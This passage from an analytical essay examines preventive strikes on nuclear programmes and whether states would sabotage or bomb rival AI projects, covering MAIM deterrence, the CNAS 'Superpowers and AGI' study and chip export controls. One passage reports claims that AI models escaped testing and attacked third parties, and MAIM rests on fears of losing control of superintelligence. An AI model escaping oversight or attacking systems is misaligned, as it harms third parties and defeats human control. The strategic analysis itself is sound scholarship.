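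It is less clear that the raid made an Iraqi bomb less likely. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. After the raid, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which would have given it a bomb without a reactor. Some of Iraq's nuclear sites escaped American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. Defenders of the raid argue that Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981 and that Israel deprived him of one route to it. Critics think the raid led Iraq to replace a slow programme that inspectors could watch with a larger, secret one. If they are right, the raid increased the danger it was meant to remove.

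In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq to remove its suspected weapons of mass destruction. Five months earlier, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. UN inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme by the time of the invasion. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. British and American inquiries in 2004 found the intelligence behind the invasion unreliable, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*.

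Western intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion partly because it had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War. Inspectors found after that war that Iraq had been closer to a bomb than analysts had thought, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. Saddam also obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think that he might still have chemical weapons. President George W. Bush argued in October 2002 that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. By this reasoning, a government needs less evidence to attack as the harm it fears grows. A government that thought a rival's AGI would leave it permanently defeated could use the same reasoning to justify attacking a programme that was nowhere near success. The false belief about weapons was not the only motive for the invasion, which also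 came from the wish to overthrow Saddam, among other motives.

### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined a campaign that lasted twelve days. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's main uranium enrichment plants. Iran denies that it wants a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attack, according to *ഇറാൻ ആണവപദ്ധതിയിൽ ആശങ്കയുമായി യുഎൻ*, a report in the Indian newspaper Metro Vaartha. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

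Nobody outside Iran can now verify where that uranium is. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. In March 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported experts' warnings that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs, if processed further. On 12 June 2025, Iran had also told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the agency told its members in a confidential report that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

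The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, with the same stated aim. This time a long war followed, and The New Arab puts the death toll at 8,000 or more. Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss resuming inspections while President Trump publicly threatens more strikes.

The bombing greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It is much harder to judge how long it delayed a possible bomb, because Iran responded by shutting out the inspectors who could have helped determine this. The bombing may also have strengthened the case inside Iran for building a bomb, though the IAEA's findings do not settle whether it did.

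### When states attack nuclear programmes

Sarah Kreps, who thinks a faster AI race might be safer, earlier studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Matthew Fuhrmann. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Its statistical tests found this more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were opposed.

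The two scholars' estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance if conflict made no difference. Another team reran the calculation in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result. This confirms the arithmetic, but it does not show whether the scholars chose the right cases and variables.

Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation appeared to deter attacks. They conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they think a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. In his later survey, though, Fuhrmann gives more weight to the consequences of attacking. He thinks the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and that India gave up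 plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation.

The two accounts may fit together, because the data include plans as well as attacks. Leaders could ask for a plan because they fear a rival, and still decide whether to use it based on what they expect to lose. Kennedy's officials spent more than a year studying attacks on China, but his successor declined to make them. Such cases are also rare, so a few can greatly affect the statistics.

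### What separated attack from restraint

States have usually attacked targets that could not do them unbearable harm in return. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, and Syria bulldozed the site instead of fighting back. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme, but the North could have devastated Seoul, and a deal ended the crisis. Nuclear weapons seem to make attacks rarer still. Soviet leaders seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal, but did not attack. Fuhrmann records one attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War. They landed nowhere near it.

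The threat of conventional retaliation is less reliable. Iran had missiles that could reach Israel and American bases, and its enemies attacked it twice.

Good intelligence can make an attack easier, since a government has to know where to aim. Israel knew where the reactors in Iraq and Syria were. But whether leaders recognise how little they know may matter as much as what they know. In 1964, Robert Johnson counted the known gaps in American intelligence on China's programme as a reason not to attack. In 2003, Bush's government was sure enough of its mistaken picture of Iraq to invade.

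Whether a delay seems long enough depends on how much leaders fear the rival. Four or five years seemed too little to American officials who had come to think they could live with a Chinese bomb. Israel had no guarantee that its 1981 attack would permanently stop Iraq either, but Begin thought an Iraqi bomb would mean the destruction of his country. The delay also depends on the number of targets. Iraq and Syria each relied on one main facility, whereas Fuhrmann, writing more than a decade before the attacks on Iran, listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again after eight months.

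### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

AI is harder to destroy than a nuclear programme because software can be copied. A company can store copies of a model's weights in several countries, so an attacker who destroys a data centre may not destroy the model. Iran's enriched uranium is the nearest nuclear parallel, because it is compact enough to hide and can outlast the plants that made it, but Iran cannot duplicate it. The owner of a copied model would still need large numbers of chips to run it widely or train a better one, so attacks on hardware could slow an AI programme without reversing the progress already made.

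AI infrastructure is also spread among many buildings, though a few parts of the supply chain are concentrated. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists limits on the AI race including the number of advanced chip factories, the machines that print circuits onto chips, the electricity supply and a few hundred elite engineers. An attacker might see a chip factory as another Osirak. Destroying one would cut the supply of future chips but leave the rival with those it already had. It would probably also hurt the attacker, since American and Chinese companies depend on some of the same suppliers.

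Private firms run most of the leading AI projects. Ferguson describes one race among about five companies and another between the two superpowers. A government might hear of a breakthrough at a rival's company without knowing whether the rival government controlled the work, or even understood it. Data centres also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses, so an attack could do wide damage unrelated to AGI. States have attacked civilian projects before, including Osirak and Iran's power station at Bushehr.

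In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that an enemy can reach data centres and is willing to hit them, but they are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop AI research. They are more like Iraq's raids on Bushehr in the 1980s, which were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

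A country needs a certain quantity of suitable uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear weapon, and a test reveals that it has one. In October 1964, eleven of the thirteen American stations equipped to detect the electromagnetic pulse from China's test did so, and aircraft collected debris that revealed the bomb's fuel. Yet the CIA had misjudged the date of the test, even with satellite photographs of the tower at the site. AGI has no comparable threshold, and a company could train a much more capable model without any sign visible to satellites. This uncertainty might lead some leaders to hold back and others to attack on weak evidence.

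## Do plans to sabotage or strike a rival's AI projects prevent conflict or invite it?

Because AGI has no visible threshold, a government may never be sure when a rival's programme has become dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments can still restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed itself.

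### The reasoning behind MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the claim that a superintelligence project threatens other countries whether it succeeds or fails. The state that builds the system could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The fear of an accident makes reassurance harder than in the ordinary commitment problem, because a government that could prove it would never bully its neighbours would still frighten them if they thought it might lose control.

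They also claim that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. Large data centres stand above ground and need huge supplies of electricity. Burying one would take several times as long as building it above ground, and spies or disloyal employees could still get in. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres support the claim that such sites are physically exposed. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the strikes interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. But those data centres were in small Gulf states within easy reach of Iran.

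If both claims are right, a leader considering rushing to build superintelligence should expect sabotage and hold back, and so should the leader's rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as the opposite of a race because each side would slow its own work as well as its opponent's.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that critics of MAIM often confuse. The descriptive claim is that rivals will threaten and sabotage each other's superintelligence projects whether or not anyone recommends it. The normative claim is that governments should try to make this situation more stable and more likely. Someone could accept the descriptive claim and still think the sabotage would be a disaster.

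### The ladder of attacks

MAIM has a ladder of increasingly severe responses. A state begins with espionage, because it has to know what its rival is building before it can interfere. It may then use insiders or hackers to make the project fail without revealing the sabotage. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. If covert methods don't work, the state may turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and then to missiles or bombs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI, or goes to war.

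*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several ways to keep threats against rival AI projects from escalating. It says governments should tell each other in advance what steps they might take, and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have less need for missiles. They should build the largest data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They should also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.

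The last suggestion is the most promising, because a state that allows inspections lets its rival find out that an attack is unnecessary. The suggestion about cyberattacks would make rivals harder to reassure, since a government can't easily prove that it is preparing to disable only dangerous projects.

### How strong the threat has to be

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe MAIM as an analogue of MAD in which states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The smaller punishment affects how well the threat deters, because a state that defies MAIM risks losing a project rather than its cities, as it would under MAD.

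A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a state would gain V from a successful bid for superintelligence, lose M if a rival wrecked the project, and have R if it held back. If q is the probability that a rival attacks and succeeds, the state does better by making the bid when

(1 − q)V − qM > R, or equivalently q < (V − R)/(V + M).

The rival therefore has to make q at least as large as the fraction on the right. The numbers below are illustrative.

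| Case | V | M | R | Probability of successful attack needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable AGI, loss of the project | 100 | 30 | 20 | 62% |
| Decisive AGI, loss of the project | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 95% |
| Decisive AGI, nuclear retaliation | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 9% |

A 9 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter even a leading state that expects an enormous prize from AGI. If the state risks losing only some data centres, it has to be almost certain that the sabotage would work before it is deterred. The belief that AGI will be decisive therefore strengthens both the rival's motive to carry out the threat and the leading state's motive to defy it.

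Fear of losing control could make deterrence easier. If leaders thought their own superintelligence might well turn on them, V would be much smaller and a weaker threat would stop them. MAIM therefore works better the more seriously governments take this danger.

According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. On this view, the first state to build superintelligence would use it to make still better AI and to strengthen its cyber attacks and defences. If so, the state would also become harder to sabotage, and its rival would have to act before the lead became large, when the evidence of danger was still weak.

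Mutual assured destruction (MAD) puts less pressure on leaders to hurry than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does. A country with submarines that can survive a first strike can wait until it is sure it has been attacked and still retaliate, so second-strike capability reduces crisis instability. Under MAIM, a government that expects superintelligence to defeat all further sabotage has to attack before its rival builds it.

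### Seeing how close a rival is

Governments can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if they notice it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing AI projects is harder than the proposal's backers acknowledge. Satellites can't see advances in software, and as better methods reduce the computing power a model needs, the size of a data centre reveals less about the project.

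A government that cannot clearly observe a rival's AI projects can make two mistakes. If it misses a real bid for superintelligence, its threat of sabotage is useless. If it mistakes ordinary research for such a bid, it may attack without cause. Suppose that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a real bid in any given year, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90 per cent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, so even with fairly good intelligence, a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking ordinary research.

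Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer this objection by saying that they expect espionage to work well, because AI companies have weak security, and that they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. States have tolerated some observation by an enemy before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, which were mainly satellites.

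The satellite precedent only partly supports MAIM. Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't reveal how to build the missile, but a spy who can read an AI company's research can also steal it. Companies and governments therefore have good commercial and military reasons to keep such spies out. If their security improves, rivals will know less and may assume the worst. Inspections that revealed the scale and purpose of a training run but not its methods would avoid this problem, but governments would first have to agree on them.

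### Where the line falls

Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's AI projects in response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but governments may disagree about what counts as one. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. This is a more precise idea than dominance, but it could happen gradually. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and they could hand over a little more of the work each month without any single month's change seeming to justify a war.

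Defenders of MAIM can point out that deterrence has often worked without a precise red line. NATO never specified exactly when it would use nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe, and the Soviet Union may have been more careful because it did not know what would trigger their use.

Soviet tanks crossing into West Germany would have been easy to recognise. A state that threatens to attack a rival's AI project may be as unsure as the rival about what would justify an attack, and its own officials may disagree about whether the rival has gone that far. Commercial competition makes this worse, because a company that slowed its research in case its next model counted as a bid for dominance would lose ground to companies that did not.

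A clear red line can also fail to deter a rival. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to place offensive missiles in Cuba. Moscow had decided to do so months earlier, and its ships were already carrying the missiles. The warning did not prevent the crisis. American aircraft could at least photograph the missile sites as proof, but a government that accused a rival of an intelligence recursion would have much more trouble proving it.

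### How long sabotage would delay a rival

Even extensive attacks might not stop a rival for long. In one quantitative model, attacks only on computing hardware cause a delay of roughly one to five years, and the results suggest that a government could recover part of the loss by taking over the surviving chips from private companies. The attacked country would still have its researchers and probably copies of its best models.

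A short delay could still allow time to negotiate or to find better ways of controlling AI, and a state that can attack once can threaten to do it again. But the risks of repeated attacks add up. If each attack delayed the rival by two years, holding it back for a decade would take five attacks. If each had a 5 per cent chance of starting a major war, the chance of such a war over the decade would be about 23 per cent. Later attacks would probably be harder, too, because the rival would have learned to hide and disperse its work.

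The effect of a delay depends on how close the race is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that American frontier models are months ahead of China's. If that is right, a Chinese attack that delayed American companies by a year could put China ahead. American leaders would then have the same fear that had led China to attack, and they might sabotage Chinese laboratories to restore their lead. MAIM's defenders want such exchanges to end with both sides slowing down, but the exchanges could instead convince both sides that they must go faster, in secret, before the next attack.

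### Whether rivals would believe the threat

Governments constantly spy on and hack each other, so a threat of covert sabotage is credible. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival is less credible. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that the United States and China will keep most of their data centres at home, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia, for example, would be an attack on American soil.

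*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, because it would then rest on the threat of ballistic missiles alone. Every improvement in security would push a frightened rival towards more violent options. This could happen even if nobody meant to undermine deterrence, since laboratories have to improve their security anyway to keep criminals and spies from stealing their models.

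Supporters can answer that leaders who expect a rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence might accept enormous risks to prevent it. Those leaders also don't need to threaten certain retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a state can deter an enemy with a threat "that leaves something to chance", by taking steps that might lead to a nuclear war nobody intends. An attack on a data centre could be such a step. In the calculation above, adding even a modest chance of nuclear war makes M much larger, so a less likely attack would be enough to deter.

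MAIM's supporters present sabotage as a limited response that can stay well short of war. If sabotage deters only because it might lead to nuclear war, MAIM loses part of that appeal and becomes an extension of nuclear deterrence to AI research. Leaders would need to believe that a rival would risk its own destruction over a training run. States have almost never attacked the nuclear facilities of a country that already had nuclear weapons, which suggests that such threats are hard to carry out.

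The risk may also come from a country outside the main race. In most of his paper, Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. But he notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has little chance of building superintelligence itself. Russia would also have less to lose from sabotage of its own AI projects, so the threat of retaliation in kind would hardly restrain it.

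### Whether the doctrine makes attack more likely

A doctrine of sabotage could lead governments to expect attacks they had not expected before. One reader made this complaint about *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that presented the MAIM proposal. To this reader, the paper seemed to present several outcomes it favoured as inevitable, as if to create a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The same reader praised its candour, especially about the possibility of missile attacks on data centres.

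The reply is that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not invent the danger. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and officials in Beijing and Washington can work out for themselves that data centres are vulnerable. Open discussion could then make an attack less likely by showing each side what the other would not tolerate. Delaney's distinction helps here because publishing the descriptive claim does less harm the more accurate it already is. If most leaders have not yet thought of a rival's AI as a target, publishing the claim may help make it true.

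The recommendation to build better cyberweapons could make a rival more fearful of attack. Hackers often need access to a network long before they use it, and the victim may not be able to tell whether they came to spy, to deter or to prepare for war. In February 2024, American security agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, had broken into networks serving energy, water and transport systems. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis or conflict. Washington did not treat the intrusions as an act of war, but it saw them as a threat. Chinese officials would probably react similarly if they found American hackers inside their leading laboratories.

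Accidents could also be mistaken for sabotage. Training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a laboratory that expected sabotage might blame a rival. AI systems could also cause incidents that look like state attacks. TechRadar, criticizing American plans, pointed out that American companies have built models that escaped testing and attacked third parties. If such a model broke into a Chinese company's network, officials who had studied MAIM's escalation ladder might take the intrusion for its first step.

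Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM later in 2025 in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. As the title suggests, their case is comparative, so listing MAIM's dangers does not refute it unless some other policy is safer. Critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war, while Frelinger and Mueller would rather prepare to withstand a rival's success. Both alternatives depend on assumptions that supporters of MAIM doubt.

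States that already hack each other's infrastructure would probably interfere with a project that they thought would leave them defenceless, but the case that this interference would produce stability is much weaker. It requires rivals to see the danger in time, roughly agree on what counts as danger, and carry out attacks that work without starting a war. MAIM could still deter a cautious government that was unsure of AGI's benefits. A government convinced that AGI would be decisive would be much harder to deter, and its rival would be much more tempted to attack.

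### What the CNAS study recommended

People in Washington were already discussing military action against AGI before Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS appeared on 27 August 2026. In December 2025, a commentary from CNAS (2025) described ideas ranging from a "Manhattan Project" for AGI to military pre-emption to stop anyone from building it. It urged humility, on the grounds that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

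In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States should do in four situations: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one alone has it, or both have it. He adds that the boundaries between these situations may blur if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives.

He does not assume that the winner will rule the world. He considers five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power:

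- faster economic growth
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large accidents or loss of control
- political effects within each country

In CNAS's summary of the study, Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would have to turn it into wealth and power by using it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. Sometimes a state might fail to do this at all.

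His recommendations are accordingly mixed. He wants the United States to deny China technology that would help it develop AI, and to track the inputs and performance of advanced AI systems. He also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and programmes to protect American society from disruption. He recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and holding an exercise to explore when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project.

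The recommendation calls for an exercise, and most of the controversy came from what Stokes wrote about possible interventions. He wanted the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and physical force. If China achieved a "surprise technological breakthrough", he thought Washington should consider strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before the system reached AGI. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes his observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He also thought officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war when choosing targets and weapons.

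At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This goes beyond a tabletop exercise, because agencies that agreed would have reason to look for that intelligence, and some of what they learned would also help them choose targets. But Stokes did not say that China was close to AGI or that the United States should attack now, so it is wrong to describe his study as a proposal to bomb China.

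The study also differs from MAIM in its purpose. MAIM is meant to make rivals hold back, so they must know about the threat in advance, whereas Stokes wants the American government to be ready if China unexpectedly pulls ahead. Such preparations could deter China only if Chinese leaders learned of them and understood what would trigger an attack. A think tank cannot tell them that on the government's behalf, though its publications can still alarm them.

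### How people reacted

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the American watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centres because of what China might later do with them would be "the height of recklessness". He warned that it could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Stokes also accepted the danger of escalation, so they disagreed mainly about whether the option deserved serious preparation. According to Azernews, the technology website Futurism called AGI a fantasy and argued that fear of it could serve to justify preparations for war.

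TechRadar's reporter asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres if it did not trust the United States with AGI. The question is a problem for anyone who defends a right to strike first, because leaders in Beijing can argue as well as leaders in Washington that a rival might misuse decisive power. Stokes does not answer it in his recommendation, though he could say that planning for an option does not establish a right to use it.

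The recommendation became more drastic as others retold it. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, said that the study suggested military strikes and that critics widely considered the recommendation reckless. It did not mention the exercise. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, states that the database does not represent its official views. A headline on the Chinese portal China.com also said that an American think tank had proposed "military strikes", and called the proposal extremely reckless.

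The Chinese newspaper Global Times treated the study as evidence of American intentions. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that CNAS was co-founded by Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It wrote that some of these ideas might eventually become official policy as people moved between think tanks and government. It also called for international cooperation on AI and warned that treating computers, chip plants or power grids as strategic threats would ruin the global digital order.

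Global Times misused at least one of Stokes's remarks. He had said that policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and how to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and that they should do the same with AGI. The newspaper presented this as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Anyone who writes policy recommendations wants to influence policy, but his remark was about learning how a technology works before deciding what to do about it.

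Global Times is a state-run newspaper whose English editorials are partly written to persuade foreigners, so its anger is not good evidence that China's leaders expect an American attack. It does show how easily a think tank's scenario can look like a preview of government policy to readers abroad, especially when its author used to work in the White House. American analysts make similar inferences when they read Chinese military journals.

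### Plans for attack or analysis of a scenario

In 1963, the Pentagon requested a plan to bomb China's nuclear sites. No public record shows an American or Chinese official making a similar request about AGI. Such a request would be stronger evidence of government planning than *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Superpowers and AGI*, which were written by people outside government. Those writers do have influence, though. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021, and Stokes worked on the national security staff under President Obama.

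The lack of a public plan is weak evidence that no plan exists. The Kennedy administration's discussions remained largely secret for decades, and a government planning to sabotage foreign laboratories would have reason to hide it. The two documents show that some well-connected analysts now include attacks on AI projects among the options governments should discuss.

The documents show less clearly that belief in imminent AGI produced this interest in force. Stokes treats AGI's arrival as a premise and doubts that it would automatically be decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come closer to the pattern that worries security analysts. They regard superintelligence as a serious prospect and a threat to other states' survival, and they expect sabotage to follow. But they recommend threats in the hope of preventing both a reckless race and a war. The documents support only the conclusion that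 taking the possibility of powerful AGI seriously leads some analysts to consider force.

Official planning could also make an attack less likely, as Robert Johnson's doubts about bombing China's nuclear sites may have done in 1964. An exercise on AGI could raise similar doubts if its players had to deal with the consequences of an attack, including China's retaliation and its effort to rebuild. It would be much less useful if the organisers told the players at the start that a Chinese AGI would be decisive, because the players could not then question the belief that makes an attack seem worthwhile.

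## Do export controls driven by fear of a rival's AGI raise or lower the risk of conflict?

Attacks on a rival's AI laboratories remain proposals, but the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 7 October 2022. The first rules covered the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, along with the machines and expertise needed to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Since 19 November 2026 they have also covered foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

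### How far belief in AGI drove the controls

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the Biden administration's chip policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It draws on WIRED reporting that traced the 2022 export controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Several of the officials had ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that took an early interest in AI and chips.

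Those careers show that the officials knew the arguments about AGI, but not that the arguments influenced their decisions. The first rules came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to Transformer, short timelines spread among senior officials after that release. The reporting is therefore better evidence about the later rules. The article's author also considers the race to AGI largely a fiction, and so has reason to stress the influence of American beliefs over that of Chinese conduct.

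The US government gave reasons other than fear of a rival's AGI for its export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human-rights abuses. When it revised the 2023 rules, BIS said their purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The December 2024 rules added 140 organisations to a trade blacklist, and *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) lists their targets as advanced weapons, AI and computing with military uses.

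The human-rights reason fits the rules poorly, because they restricted the most powerful chips, which the facial recognition systems China has used widely in Xinjiang don't need. The military reason fits better, because supercomputers help to design nuclear weapons and missiles. A wish to stay ahead in large AI models fits best, and an official could have that wish without expecting AGI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan announced that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, instead of staying a couple of generations ahead as before.

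Belief in AGI explains the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 better than it explains any other export control. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights. A government worried only about the chips in Chinese missiles would have had little reason to go so far. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Belief in AGI probably made the controls broader and more urgent after 2022, but ordinary military rivalry could have produced most of them on its own.

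### How severe controls could provoke China

China retaliated in December 2024, a day after the new American rules, by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to the United States and tightening its reviews of graphite sales. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use these minerals. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to American government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

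China's limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, were less directly connected to chips. China restricted seven of them in April 2025 after President Trump announced global tariffs, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It broadened the restrictions that October, shortly after Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. The October rules copied American methods and would have required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with military uses.

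So far this exchange has led to bargaining. According to The Straits Times, China's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea in late October 2025, and China then suspended its ban on mineral exports for a year. In November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures against the new American rule on data centres, it extended the suspension by two months. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Voice of America that China still prohibits sales of these minerals to the American military. A long shortage could weaken American weapons production, and officials in Washington might then fear China's control of minerals much as officials in Beijing fear American control of chips.

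Controls might also give China more reason to seize Taiwan's chip factories, because a government that cannot buy the best chips would gain more by controlling the island where companies make most of them. However, an invader would probably not capture working factories, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. A stronger version of the argument is that controls reduce what China would lose if a war shut the factories. A shutdown would cut off Chinese companies' supply if they could still buy freely from Taiwan, but if controls had already stopped them from doing so, it would hurt American companies much more than Chinese ones.

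Another danger is that controls persuade Chinese leaders that Washington will never accept a strong China. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of trying to contain and suppress China. After the November 2026 rule, China's Commerce Ministry complained that Washington had overstretched the concept of national security and interfered in trade between China and third countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Such statements are partly for show, but controls also make American reassurances harder to believe, because Washington would be promising not to use its future strength against China while already using its present strength to hold China back.

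The wording of the latest rule adds to the problem. BIS (2026) announced it as a measure on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The same chips run chatbots and advertising systems, so the phrase looks more like a slogan than a forecast. But readers in Beijing could take it literally and conclude that the United States wants to keep superintelligence for itself.

### The oil embargo of 1941

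People who fear that chip controls will lead to war often mention Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America, and within weeks the sales had stopped. Japan's oil reserves would last less than two years in a war. Japanese leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that the fleet could not interfere.

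Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete oil embargo on Japan. He approved a freeze on Japanese assets that left room for licensed oil sales, but officials never released the money Japan needed to pay for the oil. He also wanted to avoid a war in the Pacific while Germany was winning in Europe. Economic pressure can therefore lead to war even when American leaders choose it as an alternative.

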